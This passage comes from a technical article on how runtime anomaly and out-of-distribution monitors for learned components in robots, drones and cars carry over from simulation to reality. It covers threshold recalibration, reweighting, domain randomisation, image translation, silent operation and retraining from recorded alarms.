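The margin failed because the real errors did not resemble the synthetic ones. Dolgov deliberately used a simple network. Better networks make much smaller errors, but they could have the same problem.

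### Resetting thresholds on a real robot

The simplest remedy is to recalculate the thresholds using normal data from the real machine. Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026), in *RAPT*, did this for a monitor of a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. A neural network learned in simulation what the robot's motion sensors normally report. Fifty times a second, it produces an expected value μ and a standard deviation σ for each reading o. Apart from a constant, the score for that reading is

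(o − μ)² / (2σ²) + log σ.

A naturally variable reading has a large σ, so the same deviation gives it a lower score. The monitor raises an alarm if the score for any single reading, or the average score over all readings, is well above its highest value in normal operation.

Munn and colleagues set these limits using three normal one-minute runs of the real robot. They then recorded 15 more normal runs and 63 with deliberate problems, including pushes, extra weight, motor failures and sensor noise. The range check in the table raises an alarm when a reading leaves its normal range.

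| Monitor | Abnormal runs caught (of 63) | False alarms (of 15 normal runs) |
|---|---|---|
| RAPT with range check | 56 | 1 |
| RAPT alone | 54 | 1 |
| Autoencoder with memory | 18 | 2 |
| Isolation forest | 16 | 2 |
| Deep SVDD | 18 | 9 |

Deep SVDD, which worked well on the simulated braking car, was the worst of the five on the real robot. The main monitor did well, especially given how little real data there was. In simulation, it had caught 72% of abnormal runs at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. The real test was too small to confirm a rate that low, because one false alarm in 15 runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.2% to 32%. The test also covered only one robot over a short period. Every run used the new thresholds, so the results don't show how many false alarms the recalibration removed.

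Recalibration restores the false-alarm rate but not necessarily the detection rate. In the normal-distribution example, suppose ordinary real images score one standard deviation higher than simulated ones, while dangerous images score the same as before. Raising the threshold by one standard deviation returns the false-alarm rate to 1%, but the share of dangerous images the detector catches falls from 75% to 37%. Normal recordings can be used to check the false-alarm rate but not to measure this drop in detection.

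The new thresholds also treat any fault present during calibration as normal. Munn and colleagues' monitor revealed badly tuned wrist motors while they were setting up the robot. If they had calibrated the monitor on that robot, it might well have missed the fault. They therefore recommend using thresholds from simulation to find differences between the simulator and the robot, and thresholds from real runs to detect new problems in operation.

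### Twelve flights with a monitored camera

The German Aerospace Center tested an operational design domain monitor in real flight. A six-rotor drone stood in for an air taxi, and a neural network looked for people around its landing pad. The tests used mannequins instead of people. In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) limited the network's domain to heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical. The monitor also checked that the drone stayed inside a permitted area.

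In six of the twelve flights, the team deliberately broke at least one limit, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. They labelled 587 of the 6,993 recorded images by hand. Across all the labelled images, 74% of the network's detections were correct and it found 51% of the mannequins, compared with 96% and 87% within the permitted domain.

So simple limits on height and speed helped considerably in predicting when the network would fail. The improvement would have been smaller, however, if fewer of the chosen flights had broken the limits. Even inside the domain, the network missed 13% of the mannequins, which is far too many if an aircraft relies on it to decide whether to land.

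A second monitor checked the same four image properties that Dario and colleagues used. For the last flight, the team covered the lens with three layers of transparent tape to blur the images. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the amount of edge detail, on a scale from 0 to 1, was at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 without it. A threshold between these values would have separated the two sets. In the runway experiment, however, a medium amount of synthetic blur did not increase the number of alarms. The tape probably blurred the images much more, so the two results don't conflict, but the flight test doesn't show how well the monitor would detect a slightly dirty lens.

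This network was trained on real aerial photographs, including some from earlier flights, so it avoided most of the simulation-to-reality gap. The monitor was not connected to the autopilot. An operator saw its warnings on a screen while a separate controller flew the drone, so the flights tested the warnings but not the handover to a fallback.

### Reweighting the simulated data

If simulation and reality differ mainly in how often each condition occurs, developers can give the simulated examples different weights. The weight of an input x is

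w(x) = p_real(x) / p_sim(x),

where the two densities describe how common x is in reality and in simulation. With weights, the p-value of a new input with score s becomes

p = [w(x) + Σᵢ w(xᵢ) · 1(sᵢ ≥ s)] / [w(x) + Σᵢ w(xᵢ)],

where 1(sᵢ ≥ s) is 1 if calibration example i scores at least s, and 0 otherwise. If all the weights are 1, this is the corrected formula from the section on alarms. Developers can also use the weights in a risk estimator's loss.

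Suppose 1% of 2,000 simulated calibration images show fog, but the system will operate at an airport where 20% of images show fog. Each foggy image gets a weight of 20 and every other image a weight of about 0.81. The 20 foggy images then make up a fifth of the total weight, so the threshold depends heavily on them. By the standard formula (Σw)² / Σw², the weighted set is equivalent to only about 430 equally weighted images.

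Reweighting cannot help with real images that have no simulated counterpart, because the weight is infinite when p_sim(x) is zero. Dolgov left reweighting to future work because synthetic and real images of satellites hardly overlap. Reweighting also assumes that the same input is equally dangerous in simulation and in real operation, so it cannot correct for skids that the simulator leaves out.

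Developers can test whether simulated and real images overlap by training a classifier to tell them apart, which requires no examples of failures. If the classifier is nearly always right, reweighting whole images won't work. Developers may still be able to reweight by a few recorded conditions, such as weather, speed and time of day.

### Varying and translating simulated images

*Domain randomisation* varies the simulation so widely that reality should look like another variation. Dolgov tried a simple version that randomly changed brightness and contrast and added blur, noise and glare. In soft light, this lowered the average orientation error from 67 to 57 degrees, and all three training runs improved. In harsh light, the change was no larger than the differences between runs. The added effects imitated gentle changes in lighting, while the harsh lamp produced sharp highlights and hard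 shadows. Even with randomisation, the 90% margin was still far too narrow, containing the true value for only 33% to 38% of images in soft light and 13% to 15% in harsh light.

Adding more variation does not always help. Mohamed and Huang found that training on five densities of fog gave a slightly worse result in real fog than training on one. Randomisation has a further disadvantage for an OOD detector, because a detector trained on random blur treats blur as familiar and stops warning about it, even if the network it monitors still fails on blurred images.

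*Image translation* uses a neural network to make simulated images look real while keeping their labels. Stocco and colleagues needed the real car's position on the track, but the car could not measure it. They trained a translation network called CycleGAN on about 12,000 unpaired simulated and real images. CycleGAN then made labelled simulated images look realistic, and they trained another network on the results to estimate the car's position. On real images, the average error was 2.3 centimetres, or 4% of the road's width.

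That is good evidence for translation on a single indoor track with thousands of real images available. It is less clear how translation would work for a rare hazard, because the translation network learns what real images look like from ordinary ones and might well remove the strange object or glare that the monitor is meant to detect.

*Generative world models* learn from recordings to produce new sensor data, typically by predicting the next images from earlier ones and the vehicle's actions. A developer can use such a model as a simulator, for example by asking for snow on a familiar street. Lambertenghi and colleagues count these images as synthetic even if the model learned their appearance from real ones. The model is likely to be least reliable for conditions that are rare in its training data, which are often the ones developers most want to simulate.

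Monitors developed in simulation still need real-world tests, even when the simulator is realistic. *EvoEye* (2026) presents a driving monitor that its developers improve through repeated simulation. They suggest that more realistic simulators, such as NVIDIA's ReSim, could narrow the gap between simulation and real driving, but say they still need real driving data to find out whether the monitor transfers.

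Developers can measure part of the gap without failure data by recording an ordinary real drive, recreating it in the simulator or world model, and comparing the monitor's scores on the two. If the scores differ, a threshold set in the simulator will not carry over. If they agree, the threshold is probably suitable for ordinary driving, but its performance in dangerous conditions is still unknown.

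### Silent operation

A monitor can also run silently in a real car while a person drives. Engineers record when it would have raised an alarm, but it has no effect on the car. The German drone flights were similar, since the autopilot did not use the monitor's output.

Silent operation measures the false-alarm rate directly in the real mix of weather and traffic. If a monitor raises no false alarms in 300 hours, its true rate is below one per 100 hours with 95% confidence, provided that the hours are representative. If the test car also carries extra sensors that measure the true distance to obstacles, engineers can find out, without a crash, when the learned component was wrong and whether the monitor detected the error.

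The method misses some situations because the human driver avoids them. If a network steered, its small mistakes could carry the car towards the edge of the road, where the camera would record images unlike any from the human's drives. Good performance while the monitor runs silently is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform once the network had let the car drift.

Operators with large fleets could collect much more of this evidence. An outsider would need to know how often the monitor raised an alarm, how many alarms were correct, how many failures it missed, and how far the vehicles drove in each condition. Crash investigations such as NHTSA's inquiry into Tesla reveal some of the missed failures, but not the other figures.

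### Learning from recorded alarms

Recorded alarms can show developers what is missing from their training data. *Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components* (Esen and Liao, 2023) describes an automated parking system from the car supplier DENSO. In simulation, its object detector usually failed to recognise animals because it had not been trained on any. A monitor that compared the detections with estimates of depth and motion reported a higher risk, and the car stopped. Esen and Liao propose collecting images of animals after such alarms and retraining the detector, but they have not tested this on a real car. Developers plan a similar process for the robot detector that moved from Genesis to MuJoCo, refining it after each mission with the data collected.

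Data recorded only when the monitor raises an alarm are a biased sample, because they leave out the failures it missed. If the monitor detects large animals and misses small ones, retraining on these data will mostly improve the detection of large animals. The data will also make the monitor look better than it is.

Developers also have to label some of the moments without an alarm to find the failures the monitor missed. This takes a lot of work. If the component fails once in every 2,000 of these moments, labelling 10,000 of them at random will reveal about five failures. Choosing moments just below the alarm threshold would probably reveal more, but it would leave out the failures with low scores, which are the hardest for the monitor to detect.
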